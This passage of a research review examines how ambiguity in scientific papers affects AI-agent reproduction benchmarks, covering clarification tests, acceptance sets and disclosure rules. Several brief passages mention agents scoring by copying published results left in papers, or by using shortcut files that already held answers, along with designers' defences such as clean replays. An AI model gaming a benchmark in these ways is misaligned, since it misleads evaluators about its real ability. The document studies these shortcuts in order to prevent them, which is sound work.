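An agent that scores 8 per cent on such papers could therefore be making no programming errors. The ceiling also makes it harder to tell agents apart. With twelve readings, an agent that implements every reading correctly would score 8.3 per cent, while one that gets 60 per cent of its programs right would score 5 per cent. The agents differ by 40 points in skill but only about 3 points in score, a difference that could easily go undetected in a benchmark with a few dozen papers.

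Giving an agent five tries raises its score without making the paper any clearer. If the agent can't see the published number, it has up to five different answers and no reason to prefer the right one.

The possible readings of an ambiguous passage are rarely equally likely. Suppose specialists would choose three readings 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, and authors intend them at the same rates. An implementer who always picks the most common reading succeeds on 70 per cent of such papers. One who picks each reading as often as specialists do succeeds on 54 per cent (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). If the readings were equally likely, the success rate would be 33 per cent, so assuming equal probabilities can make a paper look much less clear than it is to someone who knows the field. A benchmark can estimate the real probabilities by giving the paper to several specialists and asking each separately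 what they would do.

### When every agent guesses the same way

AI agents are a cheaper source of these probabilities than specialists, but agents that share a model tend to make the same choices. In the trading study by Gao and Xiao, 150 agents analysed the same fund, and one question was whether the market had become more efficient. Of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87 per cent measured efficiency with autocorrelation, which tests whether past price changes predict later ones. All the agents running Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio instead. If the study had used only Opus agents, the choice of measure would have seemed settled.

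Shared habits also affect the list of choices. Gao and Xiao repeated their assessment of the ten management papers with a model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models gave the same rating to 66 per cent (221) of the 334 options that appeared on both lists. For one paper, the second model never listed a control for different trends between groups, which the first assessment had included in every combination. The published conclusion then held in 46 per cent of the combinations instead of 10 per cent.

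Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists of choices from several models. This helps only with habits the models don't share, so specialists who haven't seen the models' lists should contribute choices too.

### The clarification test

A clarification test measures the effect of missing information directly. The same agent tries to reproduce each paper twice, once with only the paper and once with the missing details supplied, and the benchmark subtracts the first score from the second. The supplied details should specify the choices the authors made without revealing their results.

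Suppose two hypothetical agents each match 30 per cent of the results when they have only the papers, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equal. With the missing details, the first matches 80 per cent and the second 35 per cent. The first agent could already do most of the work but didn't know which of the possible methods to use. The second fails mainly for some other reason, such as poor programming.

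The extra text may help for reasons unrelated to the missing choices, such as reminding the agent of a step already in the paper or describing the method in a form that is easier to turn into code. The test therefore needs a control in which the agent receives an equally long passage of irrelevant detail, such as the history of the dataset. The table adds invented scores for this control.

| | Paper alone | Paper and irrelevant detail | Paper and missing details |
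|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| Second agent | 30 | 35 | 35 |

The missing details now account for 40 of the first agent's 50 points and none of the second agent's five.

The control text must be harmless as well as irrelevant. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) replaced each task's specification with one from another task and found that agents did worse than with no specification at all. Such a control would lower the middle score and make the missing details look more valuable than they are. A second control could restate choices that the paper already makes clear, in the same style as the missing details, to measure how much of the gain comes from clearer writing. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) rewrote software requests in a different style without changing their content, and none of the eight comparisons showed a significant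 effect. This suggests that style may matter little, but it may matter more in a methods section, which is harder to follow than a request to fix a bug.

The benchmark should compare an agent's scores on the same paper with and without the missing information, because papers vary greatly in difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which applies equally to one agent under two conditions. The formula uses the variance of the difference in scores on each paper. This variance is usually smaller than the sum of the two separate variances, because a difficult paper tends to lower both scores.

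The second agent may gain little even when the papers are unclear, because it may solve only the easiest tasks, which may be the ones with nothing missing, or it may be unable to use the details it receives. To measure a paper's gaps, a benchmark needs an agent that usually succeeds once it has every detail. An agent that already scores 95 on the paper alone is also no use for comparing two clarifications, because it can gain at most five points.

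### A clarification test on 36 papers

*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind, without the control. It has 100 tasks from 36 papers on language processing published in 2024. In each task, an agent must write one function, a self-contained piece of a program, from the paper's description of an algorithm. The agent can search the rest of the paper, the cited literature and the remaining code. The function passes if it gives the right output in all ten test cases. The best system, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 39 per cent of the tasks.

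The researchers compared every description with the original code by hand and recorded what was missing or different. They then gave this information to agents running three other models. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 22 to 47 per cent, GPT-4o mini from 17 to 22, and o3-mini, at its lowest reasoning setting, from 18 to 22. The last two gains, of five and four tasks out of 100, could easily be chance, but DeepSeek-V3's gain of 25 tasks is too large for that.

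Xiang and colleagues sort the missing details into four types:

- settings such as the batch size
- safeguards against numerical problems such as division by zero
- design choices such as how to split the data
- programming practices such as when to stop training early

Some of these are ordinary craft that a paper could reasonably leave out. Others would change the result.

Underspecified papers account for only part of the 25-point gain. The researchers identified missing details by comparing the code with the passage describing the algorithm, usually a single subsection, and some of these details appeared elsewhere in the paper. The agent could have found those by searching, so supplying them also made up for poor searching. Without a control, it is also unclear how much the extra explanation helped with the coding itself. More than half of DeepSeek-V3's functions still failed with the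 details supplied, so missing information was only part of the difficulty.

A benchmark can also estimate what an agent would gain by asking questions, without employing anyone to answer them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on complete and incomplete versions of the same office and programming tasks. Whenever an agent asked for information about an incomplete task, the researchers replaced its score with its average on the complete version. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the answer would have supplied everything that was missing.

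### Removing details one at a time

The clarification test shows the combined effect of all the missing details. To find out which ones matter, benchmark designers can start with a complete description and remove details one at a time. They can also remove progressively more details to produce a difficulty curve.

A benchmark needs rules for removing information. To create their artificial gaps, Ma and colleagues told a language model to change exactly one important detail, leave everything else as it was, and avoid words such as "missing" or "unspecified" that would reveal the gap. They also excluded minor details such as the random seed.

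Kim, Gwon and colleagues removed information in a fixed order from 192 requests to fix software bugs and tested four models. Removing the additional notes, the computing environment and the steps for reproducing the bug lowered the success rate by only 1.8 percentage points in total. Removing the description of the desired behaviour next lowered it by a further 8 points. On a curve that shows only the number of missing details, this drop would seem to come from removing a fourth detail, whichever detail it was. Changing the order, or averaging over several orders, avoids this mistake. The researchers tried other combinations and found that the description of the desired behaviour still mattered.

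In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a steeper decline in task completion as details were removed. They began with tasks that several leading models could complete at least once in three attempts, so that failures after a removal would not simply reflect a lack of ability. In one set of tasks that required several software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100 per cent of the originals, 60.5 per cent with one detail removed and 38.7 per cent with two. When it could ask a simulated user questions, it completed 73.7 per cent with one detail removed and 80.6 per cent with two.

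This curve probably exaggerates the effect of removing a detail. Each of the 100 incomplete tasks came from a different original, so the tasks missing one detail were not the same as those missing two. The percentages fit 38 tasks in the first group and 62 in the second. Pu and colleagues had also chosen half of the 100 because agents had failed them in every earlier trial. That selection suits a test of whether agents ask questions, but the resulting figures don't measure how much a typical omission hurts performance. To measure that, researchers would have to choose which details to remove without looking at the results, and also keep the removals that turn out to be harmless.

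Pu and colleagues also discarded cases where removing information left a different but complete task. For example, if a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses the age limit, an agent that lists every user has followed the request as written. A benchmark of scientific papers can't discard such cases as easily, because many omissions in real papers, including the missing step in the graph attention network, also leave a different but complete task.

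### Removing code instead of text

In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) applied progressive removal to research code. Their benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already reproduced. They selected 85 functions, averaging 26 lines each, from the papers' code and deleted the contents of one or more at a time. The agent received the incomplete code, the command for running the experiment, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It passed if all its results were within 5 per cent of those from the original code.

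The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The last column is the square of the first, which is the expected rate if an agent were equally likely to succeed on every function and each success were independent of the others.

| Model | One function deleted | Two functions deleted | Two functions, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
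| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions deleted, most models had a pass rate close to zero. The pass rate falls steeply as more functions are deleted, mainly because an agent has to get every function right. Even a 35 per cent chance of getting each function right, multiplied across five functions, gives only about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing.

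AutoExperiment's curve mostly shows how agents cope with writing more of the program, because deleting a function from the code adds work while the paper still describes what the function should do. Deleting a sentence from the paper would instead leave the amount of work unchanged and give the agent less information about it.

One of its experiments comes closer to measuring the value of the text. With one function deleted, GPT-4o passed 35.3 per cent of the tasks when it could read the paper and 34.1 per cent when it could not. The agents could often work out the missing function from the code around it. As the researchers deleted more functions, the paper helped more. Without it, GPT-4o failed every task once four functions were missing. A benchmark that supplies most of the code can therefore understate the harm done by a badly written paper. To measure the effect of missing text, it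 should delete the same functions every time and change only the description.

AutoExperiment also shows that repeated attempts are far from independent. GPT-4o passed 35.3 per cent of the tasks in one attempt and 48.2 per cent in at least one of five. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be 89 per cent. Some functions were much harder than others, and the agent kept failing the same ones. A model's five guesses at a missing detail may be similarly repetitive, and its score would then be well below the 35 or 60 per cent in the illustration of the guessing ceiling.

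### What the score should include

A single success rate can hide the effects of missing information. AM-Bench has 48 tasks, each in a complete version and in six versions with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. It was run with five models in four scaffolds, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the constraints were unclear, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73 points. Part of that fall was inevitable because the benchmark still scored agents on constraints they had never seen. A reproduction benchmark does the same when it accepts only the authors' unstated choice. Recording separately whether the program ran, whether it followed the stated method and whether its result matched the published number would show where the missing detail had its effect.

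Missing information may also raise the cost of a task without lowering the score. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reduced the specifications of five programming tasks to a short statement of what the user wanted. The cost rose by 29.7 per cent, while the success rate fell by 1.9 points, which could be chance. The agents probably recovered much of the missing information by exploring the code, and someone with only a paper has less to explore.

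It isn't settled whether ambiguity or omission does more harm. In AM-Bench, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, for goals, context and constraints alike. But Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" could be particularly difficult, because agents guessed confidently where a complete omission might have prompted them to ask a question. A benchmark should include both kinds of gap and report the results for each separately.

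### Cost

The whole design is affordable for analyses that take seconds to run. Gao and Xiao spent $28 to $96 per paper, with a median of $56 and about three hours of agent time. Miao and colleagues paid about $100 for several thousand analyses of one question. A clarification test with 50 papers, three conditions and five runs each needs 750 attempts, which would cost at most $750 under the limit of one dollar per attempt that Kim, Wilf and colleagues set. The experts' time would probably cost more than the computing.

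Money is usually better spent on more papers than on more runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated scores on the same problem in a programming benchmark, depending on the model. With a correlation of 0.8, differences between problems account for 80 per cent of the variance, and more runs cannot remove that part. Repeated runs are still needed to separate the two kinds of variance within a paper, but a few for each reading may be enough.

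The design is much less practical when one attempt means training a large model for weeks. One way to reduce the computation is to test every reading on a smaller version of the problem, then run the full version only for the readings whose results differ most. Kim, Wilf and colleagues shortened some of their experiments and found that the shortened and full versions nearly always gave the same pass or fail result. But a choice that has little effect in a small model may still matter in a large one. For an experiment on mice or a rare telescope observation, testing even two readings may be impossible. In those cases, a benchmark can list the choices that experts consider open, but it can't measure how much they matter.

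## What should a fair reproduction benchmark disclose, and which answers should it accept?

A clarification test shows how much an agent loses when details are missing. The benchmark's designers still have to decide which details to supply, and what to do with a reasonable answer that differs from the published one. These decisions depend on each other. The *acceptance set*, A, is the range or list of results and methods that a benchmark counts as correct. In the simplest case it is a range of numbers, and the benchmark is fair to careful reproducers if

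y(c) ∈ A for every c in C(P).

If some admissible reproduction gives a result outside A, the designers can either supply a detail, which shrinks C(P), or accept more answers, which expands A.

### The case for leaving details out

Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, regards the details that papers omit as useful test material. An agent with internet access can look up the answer to almost any solved problem, so a test made of solved problems may only measure how well it searches. The agent cannot look up a step that nobody has published. Designers could also make a test easier or harder by choosing papers that omit less or more. A teaching review explains nearly everything, while a short physics letter may compress a month of calculation into "straightforward algebra yields".

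But Abram warns that this difficulty is hard to calibrate. A paper may look forbidding but be easy to reproduce because the hard part was having the idea, or it may look easy but depend on an undocumented numerical trick. An agent that finds and corrects an error in a paper will get a different answer, which the benchmark will score as a failure.

Skipped algebra and undocumented tricks are very different test material, even though neither is on the internet. A competent physicist can work out the algebra, which has one right answer. But if the trick is an arbitrary cut-off, even an expert has to guess it because it can't be derived.

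There is also a practical argument against spelling everything out, because people don't list every constraint when they hand work to a colleague. A programmer asked for a tool that tracks changes to one folder would know not to let it overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. If a test includes that warning, it measures whether an agent follows instructions, and the score may overstate how useful the agent would be to someone who didn't think of the warning. Leaving the warning out is fair here because almost every programmer would agree on the requirement.

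### A hard task and a valid task

Koutian Wu's *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks* describes a disagreement over a photosynthesis task for a science benchmark. Agents were failing the task, and a reviewer wanted to know whether they were failing for the right reason. They had to program a leaf model that calculates how fast the leaf absorbs carbon dioxide and how far its pores open. Each depends on the other, so the program has to adjust both until they are consistent. The instructions gave neither the equations nor the constants, and the benchmark compared the output with a hidden reference solution.

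Wu's own AI agent tested the task by changing the reference solution in ways that a plant scientist might defend. One change was to the Michaelis constant K, the concentration at which an enzyme works at half its maximum speed. In its simplest form, the speed at concentration C is

v = v_max × C/(C + K).

In an invented example where C is 30, raising K from 30 to 40 lowers the speed from 50 to 43 per cent of its maximum. A benchmark with a 5 per cent tolerance would reject the second answer, even if nothing in the instructions ruled it out. In the real task, some of the agent's defensible changes failed the checks badly.

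The agent concluded that the task amounted to guessing the reference solution. Wu objected that supplying every constant would leave only the programming, which leading agents already do well. The agent then reread the task and recognised that the constants came from an established combination of the Collatz model of photosynthesis and the Ball–Berry model of leaf pores, as used in a line of land models for climate research.

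This led to a distinction between hard tasks, which a correct expert has to work to pass, and valid tasks, which an expert who reasons correctly can pass. The original task was hard but not valid, because an expert could choose a different accepted model and fail. Wu proposes disclosing as little as possible beyond "the context needed to make the target unique". For the leaf task, that meant naming the family of models, correcting a false statement about the input data, and stating whether the light measurement in the data was already the quantity the model uses, since a leaf doesn't absorb all the light that falls on it. The task description still left out the constants and equations, and agents kept their internet access.

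Naming the model family may not be enough, because scientists revise their models. If two versions in the same family use different constants, the task still has two correct answers. Wu intended to rerun the agents after the changes, but another failure wouldn't show that the task had become valid, because agents fail both hard tasks and unclear ones. A better check would be to give the revised instructions to several plant scientists who haven't seen the reference solution, and see whether their answers fall within the tolerance.

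### When finding the convention is the skill

Wu's rule works well for the parallax correction in the Milky Way study, whose sign is in a paper that Rix and colleagues cited. An agent that can open the cited paper can work out that it should add 0.02, so the target is already unique and the benchmark need not disclose more. Telling the agent to "add 0.02" would remove a test of whether it reads as carefully as an astronomer. But if the benchmark blocks the internet and supplies only the main paper, the same omission makes the task invalid, because whether a target is unique depends on the available materials as well as the wording.

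But the same study doesn't define its dust mask, and skill alone can't identify exactly which stars Rix and colleagues left out. The benchmark's designers would have to specify the mask or accept several.

Many conventions are harder to classify because specialists share them without writing them down. If 19 out of 20 specialists would make the same choice, benchmark designers can reasonably expect an agent to make it too. But if only 14 would, requiring that choice would fail six competent people. The designers can't tell which case applies without asking specialists, because their own sense of what is obvious is a poor guide.

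A benchmark may be meant to test whether an agent notices that a paper leaves a choice open. Disclosing the choice would defeat that purpose, and so would scoring the agent against one hidden number, since it could guess correctly without noticing the choice. A better benchmark would accept any reasonable reading and give separate credit for reporting the choice and how much it changes the result.

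### Numbers within a tolerance

*REPLICATIONBENCH* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) divides 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most written by one of the paper's authors. The agent receives the data, detailed instructions and the paper with the relevant results removed, and must return numbers. Authors set a tolerance for each answer to allow for sampling and numerical differences between equally correct programs. If a task requires several numbers, the agent gets credit only if all of them are within tolerance.

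One task is to count the stars in Gaia's second data release that meet four conditions, including a distance of no more than 250 parsecs along the plane of the Galaxy. The expected answer is 864,268, and the instructions don't mention a zero-point correction. If the paper doesn't settle this either, an agent might reasonably add to each parallax the 0.029 milliarcseconds suggested by that release's quasars. Every star would then seem slightly closer, so the limit would include stars with uncorrected distances of up to about 252 parsecs, and the count would rise by roughly 1.5 per cent. A count has no random error, so a tolerance meant for numerical differences would probably exclude that answer.

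Strict scoring sometimes correctly rejects a plausible result. In another task, OpenAI's o3 had to find how complex a model of a radio receiver should be. It found the expected steep rise in the evidence followed by a slow fall, but put the peak in the wrong place. A reviewer who had written the task thought the agent had captured the spirit of the task. But the agent had used a different formula from the one written out in the paper, so its attempt was not an acceptable reproduction.

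Removing a paper's results stops agents from copying them. When Ye and colleagues left them in, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19 to 46 per cent. But results also help readers choose between two readings of a sentence, so a benchmark that hides them needs fuller instructions. The best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22 per cent, which is weak evidence about systems released since.

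### Rubrics and written clarifications

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) fills gaps in 20 machine-learning papers with clarifications from their authors. Agents receive these in an addendum to each paper, which also lists the parts they can ignore. One author of each paper helped write its rubric, which took several weeks per paper. The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, and a language model marks each as met or not met. The agent doesn't see the rubric. Where necessary, the grader has a private addendum with further reference information.

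The requirements cover whether the code is correct, whether the experiments ran and whether the results match. A result requirement can concern a pattern instead of a number. One is met if removing a component of a method lowers its average score in every setting tested. An agent whose scores differ from the published ones can still meet it, and an agent that finds the opposite pattern keeps the credit for its code.

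The authors' clarifications can't cover a choice the authors never noticed, which is the limit Collins found in the laser laboratories. It is also unclear whether anyone could get full marks. Starace and colleagues don't expect the authors' own code to do so, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs. In their human tests, people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in machine learning averaged 41.4 per cent on three of the papers after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each. The tasks may need more time, but the result doesn't show that an expert could get full marks. The best agent in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent, but that model is now long out of date.

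### Valid alternatives and a clean replay

*PAPERBENCHX* (Ruoyu Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to 93 papers in fields from antenna design to robotics. For each paper, a specialist chooses one claim and decides in advance which conditions to simulate, what evidence the claim needs and which other methods are valid. The specialist also writes and runs a reference solution. The agent receives the paper, the scientific software and a public specification of the task, but not the rubric, the reference solution or the grading tolerances.

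One published task is to simulate how a layered grating reflects light. The specification lists the slot widths to simulate and the evidence to provide, including checks that the simulation accounts for all the light's energy and that the answer remains stable when the calculation becomes finer. An agent can pass these checks without copying the reference program. If a feature does not appear in its simulation, the agent must leave it unresolved rather than insert the paper's value.

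Grading begins with a *clean replay*. The evaluator deletes the agent's output, copies only its submitted files into a fresh software environment, disconnects the network and runs everything again. Only evidence from this run counts, so an agent can't get credit for results saved from an earlier one. The evidence has to include items such as simulator logs and raw data, and a script that just prints the published number would lack most of it.

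The designers also run *calibration checks* on the rubric before they admit a task. They score successful, partly successful and invalid solutions to make sure that the rubric rewards real progress and not results that only look plausible. They also damage one part of a good solution and confirm that it loses marks only for requirements that depend on that part. Two other specialists then review the task for fairness.

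The best of the ten systems tested, GPT-6 Astra in the Codex scaffold, scored 59.08 per cent on average. It fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98 per cent), meaning it scored above 90 per cent on each. It earned 73 per cent of the marks for building the right model and 69 per cent for running it, but only 53 per cent for showing that the results supported the claim. On 71 tasks, no system achieved full reproduction.

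It is difficult to tell how many of those 71 tasks are hard and how many are unclear. The reference solution shows that the task's designer can solve it, but the two reviewers inspect the task without attempting it. In PRBench, by contrast, a specialist had reproduced each paper. One specialist also drafts the list of valid methods before review, and Bertran and colleagues found that fixed lists can miss many choices. A clarification test on the 71 tasks would help separate difficulty from lack of clarity.

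Withholding the tolerances is harder to defend than withholding the reference solution. A simulation accurate to 0.1 per cent can take far longer than one accurate to 5 per cent, and an agent with a fixed time limit can't plan sensibly without knowing which it needs. Stating the required precision wouldn't reveal the answer. PaperBenchX publishes the complete grading material for 12 tasks, but it keeps the other 81 secret so that they don't end up in training data. Outsiders therefore can't check whether those tasks are fair.

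The table compares the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | How it fills gaps in the paper | What it accepts | A reasonable result that differs from the published one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplicationBench | Detailed instructions, mostly by an author | Numbers within a set tolerance | Fails if it is outside the tolerance |
| PaperBench | Clarifications from the authors | Work that meets an author-approved rubric | Can earn credit for its code and for matching a pattern |
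| PaperBenchX | A specification by a specialist | Regenerated evidence that meets a hidden rubric | Can pass if the specialist allowed for the method |

### Repairing unclear tasks

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*, looked for defects in their tasks before comparing agents. They had eight agent systems try to reproduce a result from each of 60 papers, then compared the attempts with one another and with any released code. Specialists checked the findings, and 18 of the papers had problems.

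Some descriptions were easy to correct. One paper on a machine-learning method for reducing errors in quantum computing says that the model considers one feature each time it splits the data, but the released code considers all of them. Of the two reproductions, one following the text and the other the code, only the second recovered the advantage reported in the paper, so the specialists could correct the description.

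Another paper reported a value of about 0.59 for a measure of how clearly data fall into clusters, but the reproduction gave 0.29. The published value required a two-step procedure that the paper didn't describe. When the reviewers applied the described procedure to the authors' data, they got 0.24. Du and colleagues changed the task to ask for the paper's conclusion instead of its numbers. Their agent then confirmed that one method gets worse as the quantum circuits get deeper and that the other keeps its advantage.

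Du and colleagues could not repair a third paper. Its figure is supposed to show the variance of a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1. That variance can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when half the values are 0 and half are 1, but the figure shows 0.49. The released code calculates the variance of something else, and rerunning it doesn't give the published numbers either. They excluded the paper and kept the other 59.

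Claude Code with Opus 5.5 reproduced about 93 per cent of the remaining tasks. If all 18 defective papers had stayed in the benchmark unrepaired and each had caused a failure, no agent could have scored above 70 per cent. The repairs probably had a smaller effect than that, because an agent can sometimes guess the right reading or find it in the code.

Software benchmarks have had similar problems. SWE-bench, the original version of the bug-fixing test mentioned earlier, runs hidden tests on an agent's solution. In 2024 OpenAI had developers review 1,699 of its tasks. They flagged 38 per cent for unclear descriptions and 61 per cent for tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI then released 500 screened tasks as SWE-bench Verified. In 2026 it audited 138 of these, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59 per cent of the 138 had flawed tests. This suggests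 that designers should first check the tasks that strong agents keep failing, though the rate doesn't apply to all 500 tasks.

### How wide should the acceptance set be?

Widening the set of answers a benchmark accepts lets through more reasonable answers but also more errors. Suppose a benchmark uses the invented sleep paper, where two reasonable readings give 170 and 200 milliseconds and the paper reports 200. An agent writes a correct program 60 per cent of the time and chooses each reading equally often. Its faulty programs give answers spread evenly between 100 and 300 milliseconds. The table shows the percentage of all attempts that would pass under three rules.

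| Accepted answers | Correct programs that pass | Faulty programs that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 to 205 | 30% | 2% | 32% |
| 165 to 205 | 60% | 8% | 68% |
| Within 5 of the right answer for the agent's own reading | 60% | 2% | 62% |

The narrow range fails half of the correct programs. An agent could almost double its score by getting better at guessing which reading the authors used, without getting better at programming. The wide range accepts every correct program but also four times as many faulty ones. In the Milky Way study, a range covering all twelve results would accept analyses that left out the parallax correction, even though the paper calls for it.

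The last rule in the table comes closest to the agent's true success rate of 60 per cent. It accepts a result r from implementation c if

c ∈ C(P) and |r − y(c)| ≤ τ.

An agent fails if it applies the exclusion rule within each group and gets 170, because the right answer for that reading is 200. Under the wide range, 170 would have passed.

This rule takes more work to apply, because the designers have to calculate the right answer for every admissible reading. The grader also has to identify which reading the agent used. The agent's description may be wrong, so the grader should check the code and run it again, as PaperBenchX does.

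When those calculations would take too many resources, a benchmark can ask for the paper's conclusion, as Du and colleagues did. This avoids rejecting reasonable reproductions whose numbers differ, but a simple conclusion, such as whether an effect is positive, is easy to get right by luck. A benchmark can make a lucky pass less likely by requiring several separate patterns or by adding checks that don't depend on the published number, such as whether energy is conserved.

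None of these rules helps if the benchmark treats a wrong published result as the right answer, and the published result for tungsten disulphide was probably wrong. Designers can't have specialists review every disagreement, but they could let an agent challenge a published result by giving a reason that someone can check quickly. For example, the argument that a variance can't be 0.49 takes one line. A benchmark that accepted only numbers close to 0.49 would fail an agent that calculated the variance correctly.

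## Can papers be written so that they determine one reproduction?

Benchmark designers repair unclear papers after publication, when the authors may have forgotten what they did. Authors could fill in many missing details earlier by releasing their code, completing a standard template, or having someone rebuild the method from a draft. Each remedy fixes a different part of the problem, and some are much better supported by evidence than others.

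### Releasing the code and data

Working code specifies every computational choice, and AI agents have become good at running it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers with public code and data. The researchers ran the code three times and kept only results that were identical each time, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 per cent of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1 per cent. Codex often failed because software packages were missing or file paths existed only on the authors' computers, problems that Claude Code always fixed.

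Scores are even higher on CORE-Bench, which gives an agent a paper's code, data and basic instructions and asks questions about the output. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found 15 errors in its 45 hardest tasks, and 20 tasks with a shortcut, such as a saved file that already contained the answer. On the corrected version, the best agent got all 39 tasks right and several others missed only one. In a small randomised experiment on 20 papers, people who worked with an agent took less than half as long to reproduce the results.

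These scores apply to papers whose code is known to work, but many papers don't release all their code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to inspect 100 randomly chosen machine-learning papers. Of these, 87 had released code, but the system found the code behind every result it traced for only 8 per cent. It may have missed some code, so the true share could be higher. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies it reported and judged 10 per cent of them wrong or trivial.

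### What a rerun doesn't settle

Code records what the authors did but usually not why. The code for the Milky Way study, for example, would not show whether its parallax correction suits newer Gaia data.

Rerunning code also repeats any mistakes in it. When the original Berkeley water program was rerun, for example, it found one liquid again. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* points out that a bug may even be the reason for a good result. It adds that if nobody can reproduce a result without the authors' code, the paper may not have explained what made the method work.

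*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a reproduced table that matched the published one even though the paper and the code disagreed. Three agents followed the authors' instructions to assemble the table from saved results and did not rerun the experiments. An agent without the instructions recalculated the table from the supplied data and got the published numbers. It then read the code that had generated the data and found a different threshold from the one in the paper, which comparing the numbers could not have revealed.

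A rerun can reproduce a paper's numbers even when the paper's interpretation of them is wrong. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran five papers drafted by AI agents and reproduced the numbers in all of them, but asked for major revisions to four. One draft reported a change after adding embeddings (lists of numbers that represent an item's features), although shuffled embeddings had changed the result just as much.

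### A template for simulations

A template can lead authors to state choices they might otherwise leave out. Researchers have used one called ODD since 2006 to describe agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals interact. Authors using ODD are expected to give the rules each individual follows, as equations or explicit steps. When a language model controls the individuals, there are no such rules to write down, because their behaviour depends on the text the program sends to the model and on how the program handles the reply.

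Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, add five blocks to the template for these simulations:

- **Architecture:** what each individual remembers, what it can do and how it communicates.
- **Identity:** where its persona comes from, with the exact wording and layout.
- **Model settings:** the exact version of every model, how the researchers accessed it, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random its replies are.
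- **Behaviour:** how the program builds each request to the model and turns the reply into an action.
- **Validation:** the number of runs, the variation between them, and any comparisons with people or simpler models.

The behaviour block is the most detailed. Authors give the fixed text of the request, the order of its parts, how much history it includes, and what the program drops if the request gets too long. They also state how the program finds an action in the reply, what makes a reply invalid, how many times it retries, what it does if every attempt fails, and how often that happens.

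Even the layout of a persona can affect the result. Downes and colleagues cite an experiment that presented the same persona as prose, a list or a table. Across these layouts, the share of individuals who cooperated differed by up to 76 percentage points with one model but by about 1 point with another.

Downes and colleagues then reviewed 28 published simulations, checking whether a reader could determine each item from the paper and its linked materials. They found 705 choices left open, about 25 per paper, and no paper fully described its main request to the model. One person did all the scoring, and the count includes choices that may not affect any result.

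To see whether such choices matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt a simulation by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which 24 individuals repeatedly meet in pairs and choose between two letters, M and Q. A pair gains points for choosing the same letter and loses points otherwise, so the group gradually settles on one letter. Downes's team ran a baseline and seven variants 20 times each, changing one thing at a time.

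| Version | Runs that settled on M | Rounds to near-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35% | 16.1 |
| Memory written as a narrative | 45% | 15.6 |
| Memory written as structured data | 30% | 17.6 |
| Oldest memories first | 45% | 19.9 |
| Score added up over the whole game | 35% | 14.9 |
| Everyone paired in each round | 55% | 19.4 |
| Different rule for unreadable replies | 35% | 15.3 |
| Model addressed as a player | 100% | 5.3 |

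Only the last variant clearly changed the outcome, and it contradicts the original paper, which asks the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. A reader could easily miss that instruction and address the model as a player, but this would be a mistake rather than an admissible reading. The supplementary material settles four of the other choices and leaves open only how to handle unreadable replies. That choice made no difference because fewer than 1 per cent of replies were unreadable.

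The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that readers miss stated details than that omitted details change results. Downes and colleagues themselves used a temperature of 0.7 instead of the original 0.5, which they describe as easy to miss in the supplement. They also used a different model. With 20 runs per version, a difference of less than about 30 percentage points could easily go undetected, so some of the other choices may matter too.

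The papers that propose these simulation templates have not yet tested whether readers reproduce a simulation more accurately from a completed template. Even a completed template would leave some uncertainty, because companies update commercial models without notice. *VISA* (2026), which proposes a table-based template for agent-based models in general, acknowledges that no description can fully remove that problem.

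### Descriptions that software can check

*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco et al., 2026) proposes a file format that software can read and check. A file describes a task's data, required output, model, computing environment and measures of success. One file can define a problem and leave blanks, such as the model and its score, for other researchers to fill in using their own files.

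Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. The output field contains the pattern

^[A-D]$

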